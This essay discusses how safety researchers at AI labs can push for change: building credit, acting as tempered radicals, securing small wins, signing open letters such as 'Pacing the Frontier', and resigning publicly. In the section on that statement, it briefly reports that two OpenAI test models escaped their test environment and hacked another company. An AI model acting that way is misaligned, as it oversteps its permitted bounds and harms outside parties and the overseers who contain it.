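The idea that an employee can build up goodwill and use it later has a counterpart in social psychology. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) tried to explain why leaders seem to conform to their group's norms and yet are the people who manage to change them. He argued that they do these things at different times. A member who meets the group's expectations and is good at its work builds up favourable impressions among the other members. These impressions are her idiosyncrasy credits, and they determine how far she can depart from the group's expectations before it punishes her.

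Each departure from the group's norms uses up credits, and serious or frequent ones use up more. A high-status member loses fewer credits than a marginal one for the same act. If a member's balance reaches zero, the others push her out or stop thinking of her as one of them. Members have a separate balance with each group they belong to, so a researcher who says nothing about a bad launch may keep her credit with the executives while losing it with the other safety staff.

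Hollander tested the theory in 1960 with small groups of students who played fifteen rounds of a decision game. One member of each group was his accomplice, who was usually right about the best choice but sometimes broke procedures the group had agreed on, for example by speaking out of turn. Hollander varied when the rule-breaking happened. The students followed the accomplice's suggestions more often as the rounds went on and his competence became obvious. Breaking the rules early reduced his influence, but breaking them later had little effect on it if he had followed them at first.

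This only partly supports the advice to build a reputation before causing trouble. An accomplice who speaks out of turn and then gives a winning answer is still helping the group get what it wants, whereas a researcher who asks for a delay wants her colleagues to give something up. She also can't check how much credit she has, and Hollander admitted that the idea of a single stock of credit, which its owner knows about and can use, was only an approximation. He didn't think that having a lot of credit necessarily led to influence, since its owner might never use it.

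Under his theory, a leader can also lose status by taking the safe and passive course when the group expects innovation. Colleagues may likewise expect a safety researcher to object to dangerous plans. If she rarely does, they may decide that she is bad at her job or that there is little to worry about.

Experiments on minority influence give another reason to object early and often. *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter on small groups, describes a 1969 study in which Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed groups of six people 36 blue slides and asked them to name the colour. When two accomplices in each group called every slide green, the other four also said green 8.42% of the time, and 32% of them did so at least once. When the accomplices said green for only 24 of the slides, the others said it 1.25% of the time. Afterwards the participants judged ambiguous blue-green slides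 alone, and those who had sat with a consistent minority were especially likely to call them green.

A researcher who objects to one launch and accepts the next two, though she privately thinks all three are dangerous, resembles the inconsistent minority. Her colleagues can reasonably conclude that she thought two of the launches were fine. But even the consistent accomplices changed few answers, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing with them. In another experiment in the chapter, students read a case for compulsory final exams that supposedly came from a minority of students. The case tended to persuade them if the exams would start in nine years, after they had graduated, but if the exams would start in one year, they mostly thought of reasons against it. Lab employees whose shares would lose value if a launch slipped have a similar reason to look for flaws in a colleague's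 warning.

Constant dissent can also make a person less welcome in a group. Stanley Schachter's 1951 experiment, which *Conformity and Deviance* also covers, put three accomplices into discussion clubs. One always agreed with the majority, one always disagreed, and one disagreed at first but later agreed. The other members treated the one who changed his position much like the one who had always agreed, but they wanted the persistent dissenter in the club less and gave him less desirable posts. The gap was widest in close-knit clubs. In close-knit clubs discussing something relevant to their interests, members eventually began to talk to the persistent dissenter less.

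An employee can draw on both lines of research by separating her opinion from her demands. She can tell the decision-makers at every launch what she thinks of the risks, in the same terms each time, and ask for a delay only when she thinks the danger is exceptional. This would let her be consistent without frequent conflict. Her managers might still get used to her warnings and stop reading them, but they couldn't take silence as a sign that she agreed.

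## The case for changing a lab gradually from within

A researcher who saves her influence for an exceptional danger may change very little in the meantime. Debra Meyerson, who taught organisational behaviour at Stanford, studied employees who instead push for small changes all the time while trying to keep their jobs. She called them tempered radicals.

Meyerson and Scully (1995), in *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, defined tempered radicals as people who are committed to their organisation but also hold to a cause, group or set of beliefs very unlike its dominant culture, and perhaps in conflict with it. A safety researcher probably qualifies if she likes her colleagues, thinks the lab could do a lot of good, and believes it is releasing models too fast. Someone who joins a lab only to slow it down doesn't qualify, because she isn't committed to it.

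The two researchers began in the late 1980s with 30 interviews of neurosurgeons, secretaries, corporate executives and others. Meyerson later interviewed 182 people in three companies and 56 other professionals who saw themselves as agents of change (Meyerson, 2004, *The Tempered Radicals*). Her published cases show in detail how people got things done, but nearly all of them are successes, so they can't show how often the same tactics failed or how many people gave up and left before anyone interviewed them.

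### Meyerson's tactics

Meyerson described four tactics in the *Harvard Business Review* in October 2001, starting with the least conspicuous. She changed most of the names in her cases. The equivalent examples for safety staff are hypothetical.

She called the first one disruptive self-expression. A person acts on her values without asking anyone for anything, and other people notice. John Ziwak, a manager at a computer components company, started leaving work at 6 pm and generally refused calls at home between 6:30 and 9. His boss wondered whether he was committed to the job, but Ziwak kept meeting his targets. His colleagues stopped scheduling late meetings with him and then began to adopt his hours, though the company never made it a rule. A safety researcher might end every test report with a list of the things she didn't have time to test. If her colleagues copied her, people would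 start to see a report without such a list as unfinished.

Verbal jujitsu means turning an opponent's argument back on them. Tom Novak, an openly gay executive, was in a meeting when a colleague said he didn't understand why gay people had to flaunt their lifestyle. Novak replied that he wondered the same about the big picture of the man's wife on his desk. At a lab, a product manager might object to delaying a launch over a speculative risk. A safety researcher could agree that speculation is a poor basis for decisions, then ask how sure the manager is of the sales forecast behind the launch date.

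The third tactic, variable-term opportunism, means being ready for sudden opportunities and patiently creating others. Chris Morgan, an investment manager, noticed that his company's cafeteria packed every sandwich in a Styrofoam box, and asked whether it could wrap them only on request. The staff eventually found 12 more wasteful practices to stop. Jane Adams, who ran a 100-person division at a software company with an autocratic chief executive, worked more slowly. She handed decisions and important presentations to her subordinates instead of arguing with him, and within a year several of her managers were leading in the same way. A safety researcher could draft a stricter test in advance and propose it on the day an outsider embarrasses the lab by getting past a safeguard. Over time, she could also train every new evaluator to expect that kind of test.

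Tempered radicals also build alliances, sometimes with the people who seem most likely to oppose them. Paul Wielgus ran a nine-person training department at the drinks company Allied Domecq when an internal auditor questioned him about unnecessary spending. Wielgus explained the programme so enthusiastically that the two men discussed running it in the audit department, and the auditor became one of his strongest supporters. At a lab, security engineers who care little about misalignment might back a rule restricting access to a new model because they don't want anyone to steal it.

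The 2004 article added collective action, which Meyerson considered more effective when the goal is large and specific, particularly for people who can't order the change themselves. Her best example is Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose executives had decided not to offer benefits to the partners of gay employees. Barbara Waugh, personnel director of HP's research labs, first wanted to quit. Instead, she asked employees how homophobia had affected their work and turned dozens of replies into a 25-minute play. Thirteen employees performed it for the personnel managers while a chorus named competitors that already offered the benefits. Staff performed the play 60 times in six months, once for the chief executive, and HP reversed its decision within that time.

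Waugh could hardly have done this after resigning. But employees had been speaking out on the issue for ten years and competitors had already changed their policies, so HP might have conceded without the play. The concession also helped HP catch up with its competitors, whereas a lab that delays a launch falls behind them. Safety staff could copy the method by collecting accounts of launches where testers ran out of time and presenting them to executives as a group. By Meyerson's reasoning, the researcher who wants a two-month delay should look for colleagues to join her, since the request is large and specific and she has no authority to impose it. Many of Meyerson's successful reformers had some authority. Adams ran a division, and Wielgus reported to the chief executive.

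A tempered radical uses a little influence every week and expects a success to bring her more, whereas an employee who saves influence assumes that each request uses some of it up, as in Hollander's theory of idiosyncrasy credits. A tempered radical may still find it hard to decide when to act. CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing about women who work for change in their companies, describes an employee who wanted to lobby for on-site child care. She feared that she would lose a promotion if she did it immediately, and that waiting until she was senior would delay it too long.

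### Why small wins might add up

Meyerson borrowed part of her reasoning from the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, who argued in *Small Wins* (1984) that people often describe social problems in a way that makes them harder to solve. They call a problem enormous to get others to act, but this also makes everyone more agitated. Some agitation improves performance, but too much makes people overlook details and revert from recently learned responses to the first ones they learned. On harder tasks, performance suffers at lower levels of agitation.

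His remedy was the small win, "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance". Failure does little harm, the task is manageable, and people can see that they have the skills for it. When William Ruckelshaus became the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, he set aside his mandate to clean up everything. He found an obscure 80-year-old law he could use against water pollution, and on the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five major cities.

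Weick thought that one small win makes another more likely. New allies bring ideas with them, old opponents change their habits, and people who are succeeding get more resources. Opponents may not bother to resist, since they tend to assume that only big causes have big effects. Each attempt also shows who objects and how strongly. Suppose a safety researcher gets her lab to agree that nobody may test a safeguard they built themselves. She has improved the testing a little, learned which managers resent the change, and perhaps found a product engineer who would like to go further. She will need to know who her opponents and allies are if she later asks for a delay.

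Small wins should also be harder to undo. Weick illustrated this with a fable about counting 1,000 sheets of paper despite repeated interruptions. Someone who counts them in a single run can lose her place at 999 and have to start again. If she puts them in stacks of 100, she has to recount at most nine stacks and 99 loose sheets. Reorganisations similarly interrupt safety work at labs. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was a single large win, and the team relying on it lasted ten months. A testing routine that several other teams had already adopted might have survived the team's closure.

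Weick supported his argument with examples and other psychologists' findings, but he didn't test the strategy as a whole. He also thought it impossible to plan a series of small wins that leads to a major change, because small wins tend to be scattered and each one changes the conditions for the next. A researcher therefore can't count on five years of better testing to end in a decision to pause.

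He cited a study of five DuPont rayon plants in favour of small improvements. It found that minor technical changes accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in production costs between 1929 and 1960, but also that the number of minor improvements had dropped to almost zero 10 to 15 years after a major change. If labs work the same way, somebody has to win a testing requirement before safety staff can improve it, and they can keep improving it only for a while.

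Weick wrote that alarm can help when people have already decided what to do and have practised it thoroughly, so he did not think they should always play a problem down. Safety staff therefore have a reason to use quiet months to rehearse how the lab would withdraw a model or stop a training run.

### Getting executives to pay attention

The researcher can improve her own reports without permission, but a stricter rule for every launch needs the executives' time. In 1993 Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford described how employees compete for that time, a process called issue selling. In their account, no problem is important to a company in itself. Executives have time for only a few problems, and employees try to influence which ones they notice and how they understand them. This happens before anyone debates what to do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes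 issue selling as combining concerns with solutions and opportunities in a way that attracts attention and invites action.

The CGO Insights briefing gives the example of Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company. She worried that the company's advertisements were alienating Caribbean women by showing them as housekeepers and nannies, but she didn't want to seem over-sensitive, so she first rehearsed her complaint with trusted colleagues in another department. After she took it to the advertising group, the company quickly withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour.

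The researcher with the dangerous model could prepare in the same way. Before the launch meeting, she could show the head of security how she got past the safeguards and ask what objections to expect. She could offer the executives a cheaper alternative to the two-month delay, such as releasing the model to a small group of customers first. She could also talk about what a break-in would cost those customers, in addition to the risk of catastrophe. Meyerson met an environmentalist at an automotive technology company who used long-term financial arguments whenever he pushed for greener products.

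This last step is risky because executives who agree to a delay for financial reasons may reverse the decision when a competitor's launch makes waiting more expensive. They could also reasonably conclude that money was her main concern. She can reduce this risk by giving the safety reason every time, even when another reason persuades them.

Research on issue selling relies mostly on sellers' own reports. Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what made it a good or bad time to raise an issue with top management. The good signs they named most often were top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture, while the bad signs included fear. In a study published in 2001, 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital described occasions when they had tried to draw top managers' attention to something. Neither method can show what the executives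 would have done if nobody had approached them. The 1997 answers are also slightly worrying for AI safety, because employees who wait for a receptive boss will raise the fewest concerns at the labs that most need to hear them.

### Reformers in hospitals and technology companies

Katherine Kellogg, an organisational researcher at MIT, studied something closer to a natural experiment. In 2003 the body that accredits medical training in the United States limited trainee doctors to 80 hours of work a week, after exhausted trainees had made errors. For *Challenging Operations*, Kellogg followed surgeons and trainees at three hospitals for two and a half years as they dealt with the same rule, and found that only one of the hospitals made the change.

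*Operating Room* (Kellogg, 2009) compared two hospitals over 15 months during a reform to shorten surgical trainees' hours. Top managers can support such a reform without getting anyone to use it. Trainees stood to gain from shorter hours, but the study found that they might have to challenge the middle managers above them to use the new programmes. Many senior doctors believed that long hours taught surgeons to put the patient first, and trainees took their cues from them, according to MIT News. Defenders of the old system also dismissed the reform as feminine. The hospital that changed had what Kellogg calls relational spaces, where reformers could meet and work together away from opponents.

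Because all the hospitals faced the same rule, the rule alone can't explain why one succeeded. But three hospitals is a very small sample, and they may have differed in ways unrelated to relational spaces. Still, the study suggests that safety staff shouldn't stop once executives have approved a new procedure. An engineer who is supposed to halt a training run when a test fails may have to defy a manager whose deadline depends on the run. She is more likely to do so if she regularly meets evaluators, security staff and other engineers who would back her up.

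But the hospital reformers were trying to get their hospitals to comply with a limit that an outside body had already imposed, an advantage that safety staff often lack. The study is therefore better evidence that insiders can get an employer to follow a rule than that they can persuade it to adopt one.

The staff in Ali and colleagues' *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) usually had no such rule to support them. This qualitative study looked at people whose job was to make technology companies' AI products more ethical. It found that company policies often had little connection with what teams did. Leaders gave weak support, and product teams cared most about how the company measured their products. The ethics workers had little formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence and charisma. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", who pushed an agenda through the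 company on their own, often at high personal risk. That risk could be especially acute for people from marginalised backgrounds.

The study concludes that such people may act as catalysts for change, but that companies won't put ethics into practice reliably unless they address questions of power. A change that depends on one person's charm can also disappear when she leaves. OpenAI's Superalignment team may have depended similarly on Ilya Sutskever. Safety staff at labs with formal safety frameworks are in a better position than many of these ethics workers, since the frameworks require somebody to produce test results and somebody senior to read them. A tempered radical could use her small wins well by getting them written into those frameworks, although the lab can also rewrite the frameworks.

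### Whether a lab allows enough time

Meyerson's most impressive case took 30 years. Peter Grant, a black executive at a large bank on the US West Coast, tried to hire a qualified minority candidate whenever he had an opening, and asked each person he hired to do the same. When any of them were frustrated enough to quit, he told them nothing would change if they left. By the time he retired, more than 3,500 women and members of minorities had joined the bank.

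Safety staff who expect dangerous models within a few years can't work at Grant's pace, but some of Meyerson's reformers were much faster. Labs also face many of the same decisions with each new model, such as how long to test it, who sees the results and which safeguards to add. An improvement that a researcher wins at one launch can become normal procedure at the next, and frequent launches give her more opportunities. Gradual change suits these decisions well, as long as models don't improve so quickly that her tests are out of date before anyone adopts them.

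Gradual change is much less suited to preventing a single dangerous release. Grant's achievement was valuable at every stage, because each person he hired had a job whether or not he hired another. Some safety work is like this, such as fixing security holes one at a time. But an attacker who needs three hours to defeat a safeguard instead of two will still defeat it. If the lab releases a dangerous model in the second year of a five-year effort to improve its testing, the work done by then may have made little difference.

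Meyerson recognised that organisations also change suddenly, when top managers impose change or when new technology, regulation or a shortage of resources forces it. A tempered radical could prepare for this by writing procedures in advance. If an accident or a new law forces the lab to tighten its rules within a week, executives will probably start with whatever procedures already exist.

### What the role costs

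Grant put up with racial slurs for years and waited longer than his peers for promotion. Even without open hostility, tempered radicals often feel torn, according to CGO Insights, and many try to escape the feeling by leaving or conforming. They can also be lonely. One told Meyerson, "You can't keep sane on your own", and she advised others to find people inside and outside the company who shared their values.

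Becoming like everyone else is harder to notice than leaving. According to the briefing, women who learn to be insiders may become less willing to use their position for wider change, and each small test of conformity they pass strengthens the norms they object to. A safety researcher might soften one report to stay on good terms with a product team, and after a few years consider the softer version balanced. Meyerson thought small wins may be the best protection against this, because they remind people what they care about. But they could also have the opposite effect, because someone who wins a small improvement at every launch has regular evidence that she is doing good, which makes it easier to overlook that the launches themselves are becoming more dangerous.

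Both sides may also accuse her of hypocrisy. Friends who want to stop frontier AI see her taking a lab's salary while calling its work reckless, and managers who find out how she really feels may wonder whose side she is on. Some of Meyerson's advice invites the managers' suspicion, because she recommends appearing to conform while working for change behind the scenes. When HP cancelled all its conferences to save money, Waugh renamed the one she was planning on environmental sustainability a "customer visit", got rid of every poster that mentioned a conference, and told interested employees they could come. About 150 people attended, and by 2004 the company had a sustainability network of about 500 employees. Waugh admitted that the renaming was "smoke and mirrors". Safety staff can't risk doing much of this, because executives depend on them for accurate test results and may stop believing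 a researcher who has misled them about something else.

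## The case for staying and speaking openly

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argue that some lab employees should not keep their larger goals to themselves, as tempered radicals often do. They mean people who took the job to reduce the danger from AI, who think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban on building AI that could cause either. In their view, these employees can stay at the labs but should say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped building it.

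Employees with influence should also get their lab to promise not to retaliate against colleagues who speak, and should say so publicly if it refuses. Outsiders who worry about AI should praise the employees who speak and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join silently. Bagiński and Buteau want staff to criticise their companies, whereas the signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter asked companies to allow such criticism.

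An employee who follows this advice can tell her colleagues that she will race as hard as they do until everyone agrees to stop, and that she wants such an agreement. She doesn't have to ask her own lab to slow down while its competitors continue. Bagiński and Buteau compare this position to the Cold War, when the United States did not cut its nuclear arsenal unilaterally but people made clear that they would prefer mutual limits.

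Buteau had made this case to several friends at labs, and describes a typical conversation. The friend feared losing face with his colleagues, or even his job. Buteau replied that asking for a rule that binds every company is more loyal to an employer than asking it to accept the burden alone. The friend agreed with the logic but said that "the vibes are all wrong".

In their essay, Bagiński and Buteau argue that silence has drawbacks too. A job can narrow what an employee is willing to do, by steps that each seem reasonable, until all that remains of her plan is the thought that someone worse would replace her. This can happen whether or not she speaks. Bagiński and Buteau say that silence "nearly guarantees" the damage, but they offer no evidence for so strong a claim. They add that a silent employee with good motives looks exactly like one who enjoys the salary. A public statement can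 tell them apart because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice it requires. But they also advise employees to sacrifice as little as they can when making the statement, which makes it weaker evidence of sincerity.

### Common knowledge

People who favor speaking openly argue mainly that silence prevents common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Ana, Beth and Carla each think a model is unsafe, and each will object at the launch meeting only if she expects the other two to join her. A friend tells each of them, in confidence, that the other two share her opinion. All three now know that they agree. But Ana doesn't know that the friend has spoken to Beth, so she can't rule out that Beth thinks nobody agrees with her and will say nothing. Beth and Carla have the same doubt about the others,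 so nobody objects. A single email to all three with the same information would remove that doubt.

Bagiński and Buteau think the labs are in a similar position. They compare the labs to hunters who could catch a stag together but each chase a rabbit because they expect the others to. If enough people at every lab said they would support a halt, each lab could stop assuming the others wanted to race.

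This works only if the labs would stop once they trusted the others to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting even when she is certain that the other will cooperate. A lab in that position could gain by speeding up even if it knew that all its competitors wanted to slow down, so the labs would also need inspections and penalties. Public statements might help bring those about, since a government is more likely to negotiate a treaty it knows the experts would support.

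### Whether a few more voices matter

Some of the strongest objections came from Neel, a Google DeepMind researcher, in the comments under the essay. He doubted that a few more people speaking out would make a difference, because Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, was already warning about the danger, and politicians could see that some experts called the situation madness and others didn't. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to say that every lab, including their own, should shut down.

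His main opponent was Nate, who had written a book arguing for a global ban. Nate said several elected officials had noticed that nobody at the labs was making that argument. He thought that if even 12 respected people in one lab made it openly, they would change which opinions their colleagues felt able to voice, and that in time the lab's leaders might feel able to say the same. He expected labs to be easier to persuade than policy organisations, where people can dismiss a warning by saying the labs obviously don't believe it.

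Neel replied that there were better ways to change opinion inside a lab, such as circulating a memo or posting the most alarming examples of AI behaviour in a popular internal channel. Most safety staff have no public profile, so their colleagues don't know or care what they have said in public. A statement that did get noticed could embarrass the company and lead senior people to see safety staff in general as troublemakers, which would hurt those trying to persuade particular executives. Nate agreed that internal efforts were probably better for a researcher few outsiders had heard of. But he thought researchers who give interviews about their work should mention, at least in passing, that they would prefer the race to stop, because otherwise listeners conclude that the scientists have things under control.

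Neel expected that an employee who did this at a large company would probably lose permission to give interviews, and would risk her job only if she carried on after being told to stop. He admitted that his own interviews might give viewers a wrong idea of his views, but thought the tradeoff worthwhile. Nate thought that if a lab withdrew permission over such a remark, a researcher there should doubt that she had much influence at all. Neel answered that the people who handle the press don't decide how to train models, so a strict media policy is poor evidence about the rest of the company. Neel is probably right about a first warning from a press office, but Nate's reading would be more convincing if senior managers heard the complaint and upheld the warning.

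The consequences of speaking openly seem to vary between labs. An Anthropic employee who called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" said that expressing such views internally had not done them much harm, but didn't expect the same elsewhere. Nate noted that Evan Hubinger could apparently speak this way and keep working at Anthropic. Hubinger and a colleague, Samuel Marks, made further public statements in September 2026. Another commenter had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly while at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, although in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. That commenter advised looking for something to say that a lab could not fire anyone for without obviously behaving unjustly, so that even the punishment would help the cause, though this advice suits people with savings better because they can more easily afford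 to lose their jobs.

A researcher who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development later thought the call was premature, because early calls could use up political will that a later pause would need. This is the same argument as the one for saving influence with managers, applied to the public. One reply cited another 2023 statement, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because that statement set no deadline, campaigners can still show it to politicians years later.

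### What the blue slides can support

Nate's claim about 12 people resembles a finding from social psychology. In Serge Moscovici's 1969 experiment, two accomplices who always called blue slides green swayed the rest of their group more often than two who did so inconsistently. The participants were 172 women, according to the study site tutor2u. People gave four or more green answers in 43.75% of the groups with a consistent minority, according to student notes on Coggle, so the minority had little or no effect in more than half of those groups. Only 11 groups had an inconsistent minority.

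Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) studied how a minority affects private judgements. Participants named the colour of a slide, then the colour of the afterimage they saw on a white screen once the slide was gone. The researchers predicted that an accomplice who seemed to represent a minority would change the afterimages people reported, and would change them more after leaving the room. The main study and a replication both found this. The result is startling and rests on one paper, but if something similar happens with opinions at work, a dissenter may be changing minds without ever hearing anyone agree with her.

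These experiments shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Two accomplices make up a third of a group of six, whereas 12 people are well under 1% of a company with several thousand employees. They could be a third of a safety team, but its other members need the least persuading. Also, repetition made the difference in 1969, not publicity. An employee who gives the same warning at every internal meeting fits the experiment just as well as one who posts it online, so the experiment supports Neel's memo about as much as Nate's public statement.

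### Google's staff and the Pentagon

An employee takes less of a risk when hundreds of colleagues sign the same statement, and staff at Google have tried this repeatedly. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage automatically. Google let the contract expire and published principles for its use of AI, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*. In February 2025 the company reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The policy the protesters won had lasted almost seven years, but only management could decide whether to keep it.

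A larger dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow wider military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight. The US government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it had mostly used for Chinese companies, according to 김's *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* ("'We will not be divided': 957 Google and OpenAI staff protest", 2026).

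While Google and OpenAI were both negotiating with the Pentagon, some of their employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse what Anthropic had refused. They accused officials of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is Bagiński and Buteau's argument about common knowledge, applied to two companies dealing with the same customer. The organisers verified each signature but let signers remain publicly anonymous, which protected them while still showing how many had signed.

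The letter had just over 200 signatures on 26 February and 957 by 4 March. Almost 400 of the first 450 signatures came from Google employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Those signers are a tiny share of the nearly 200,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though that total includes staff in every kind of job.

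The signers at OpenAI seemed to win at once when Sam Altman said the company had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, and after critics warned that the military could use its models to watch civilians, it added a ban on domestic surveillance to its policy. The staff letter may have contributed to that ban, but so may the wider criticism. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, still resigned over the deal, according to Fortune (2026).

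Google's staff tried again in April. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, and the number soon passed 600. They argued that Google can't monitor how its models are used on a classified network cut off from the internet, so it would have to take the Pentagon's word for it (The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*).

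Within days, news came out that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it doesn't let Google veto lawful operational decisions. Google called the agreement an amendment to an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*.

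Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had been trying to stop the deal by quieter means. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes having lunch with Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and writing directly to the chief executive. Dean was a promising ally because he had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also proposed a framework for government contracts, but he says nobody evaluated it. He says senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't give in. After it signed, according to Turner, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, maintained that its AI principles hadn't changed.

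Open dissent and quiet influence both failed to stop this contract, so it is weak evidence about which works better. It does suggest that neither has much effect against a customer as powerful as the US government. The signers also only petitioned, whereas most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in the 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back. By October, several DeepMind employees had resigned over military work or were in dispute with the company about it, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

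### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a much broader statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools, both technical and for governance, that would let people control how fast automated AI development advances.

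The number of signatures rose from 1,134 at the launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, to 1,324 within a week. The timing probably helped. OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

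Many of the signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded when Gold's article appeared. OpenAI was cautious in its endorsement, saying that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

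The careful wording made this breadth possible. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi admired the drafters for separating preparing to slow down from slowing down, and for not spelling out the threat to human survival. People could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. Neel had made a similar point under Bagiński and Buteau's essay. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote there that he wished everyone could coordinate not to race to superintelligence before they knew how to make it safe. Neel replied that even someone who wanted the labs to keep racing could agree with that. So the 1,324 signatures don't refute Neel's guess that fewer than 50 employees would call for a shutdown.

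Signing the statement is hard to call dissent when the signer's employer endorses it. The signers accused no company of anything and asked nothing of their own managers. Anthropic said its own research, published the month before, had already pointed to the need for such tools, so an Anthropic researcher who signed was supporting company policy. Amodei runs the company, so his signature was hardly dissent either. A signature that carries so little risk is weak evidence that the person would accept a smaller bonus or a later launch. Signing may have taken slightly more nerve at Google and Meta, which had not publicly backed the statement, although senior colleagues there had signed as well.

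Even so, the statement did part of what Bagiński and Buteau wanted. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Some signers went much further in their personal comments. Gao wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that people had to slow it down together to survive. This was open dissent, and he published it on the same page as the signature of his own company's chief scientist, which presumably made it safer to say.

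The endorsements also give employees something to quote. Once OpenAI has said that the world may need to slow down, a researcher there can ask which test results would show that it is time to do so, and her managers can't easily treat the question as disloyal. But a lab that endorses a request to the government doesn't have to change anything until the government acts. The executives who rejected the researcher's two-month delay could sign "Pacing the Frontier" and still launch the model on schedule, citing the competitive pressure it describes.

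## The case for resigning in public

Most people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" risked little by doing so. Resigning is a much bigger sacrifice for a researcher, so anyone who advises it needs good reasons. The moral argument is that safety work at a lab makes her complicit in a dangerous project, or gives the lab a respectability it hasn't earned, so she should leave even if the lab carries on exactly as before. The strategic argument is that resigning publicly shows she means what she says and lets her say it without a manager's permission.

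These reasons can lead to different advice. If she only wants to stop taking part, she can leave quietly, but the strategic argument works only if people hear why she left.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", describes a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will exist whether or not George joins. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

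Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much well-being it produces overall, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. They count harm that George could have prevented the same as harm he does himself. Williams objected that this ignores the special responsibility each person has for their own actions. A man who has built his life around certain convictions can't treat them as one more item to add up, and if he tries, he loses his integrity, by which Williams meant something close to wholeness.

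Defenders of staying can also use the story, because Williams never claimed that George must refuse. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a 20th himself, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian answer, to shoot, was right. He objected to how utilitarians reach their answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). So a researcher can't settle her own case by pointing to George, though his story does explain why "someone worse would replace you" may not satisfy her even when it is true.

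She is also in a better position than George in one respect, because her job is to make the models less dangerous, while he would be doing the research he opposes, only more slowly. If her work does make the models less dangerous, she is acting on her convictions by staying, but her critics say it often makes them more dangerous.

### Whether safety research does harm

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues against working at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. He thinks safety researchers can't keep up as other engineers make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Like Joe Rogero, he argues that safety research often ends up improving products, and he adds that a researcher who discovers a dangerous capability may inspire a colleague to develop it. He also says that managers under competitive pressure can tell safety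 staff to do work they didn't join the lab to do. Finally, he argues that looking serious about safety helps a lab recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers, which he calls safety-washing.

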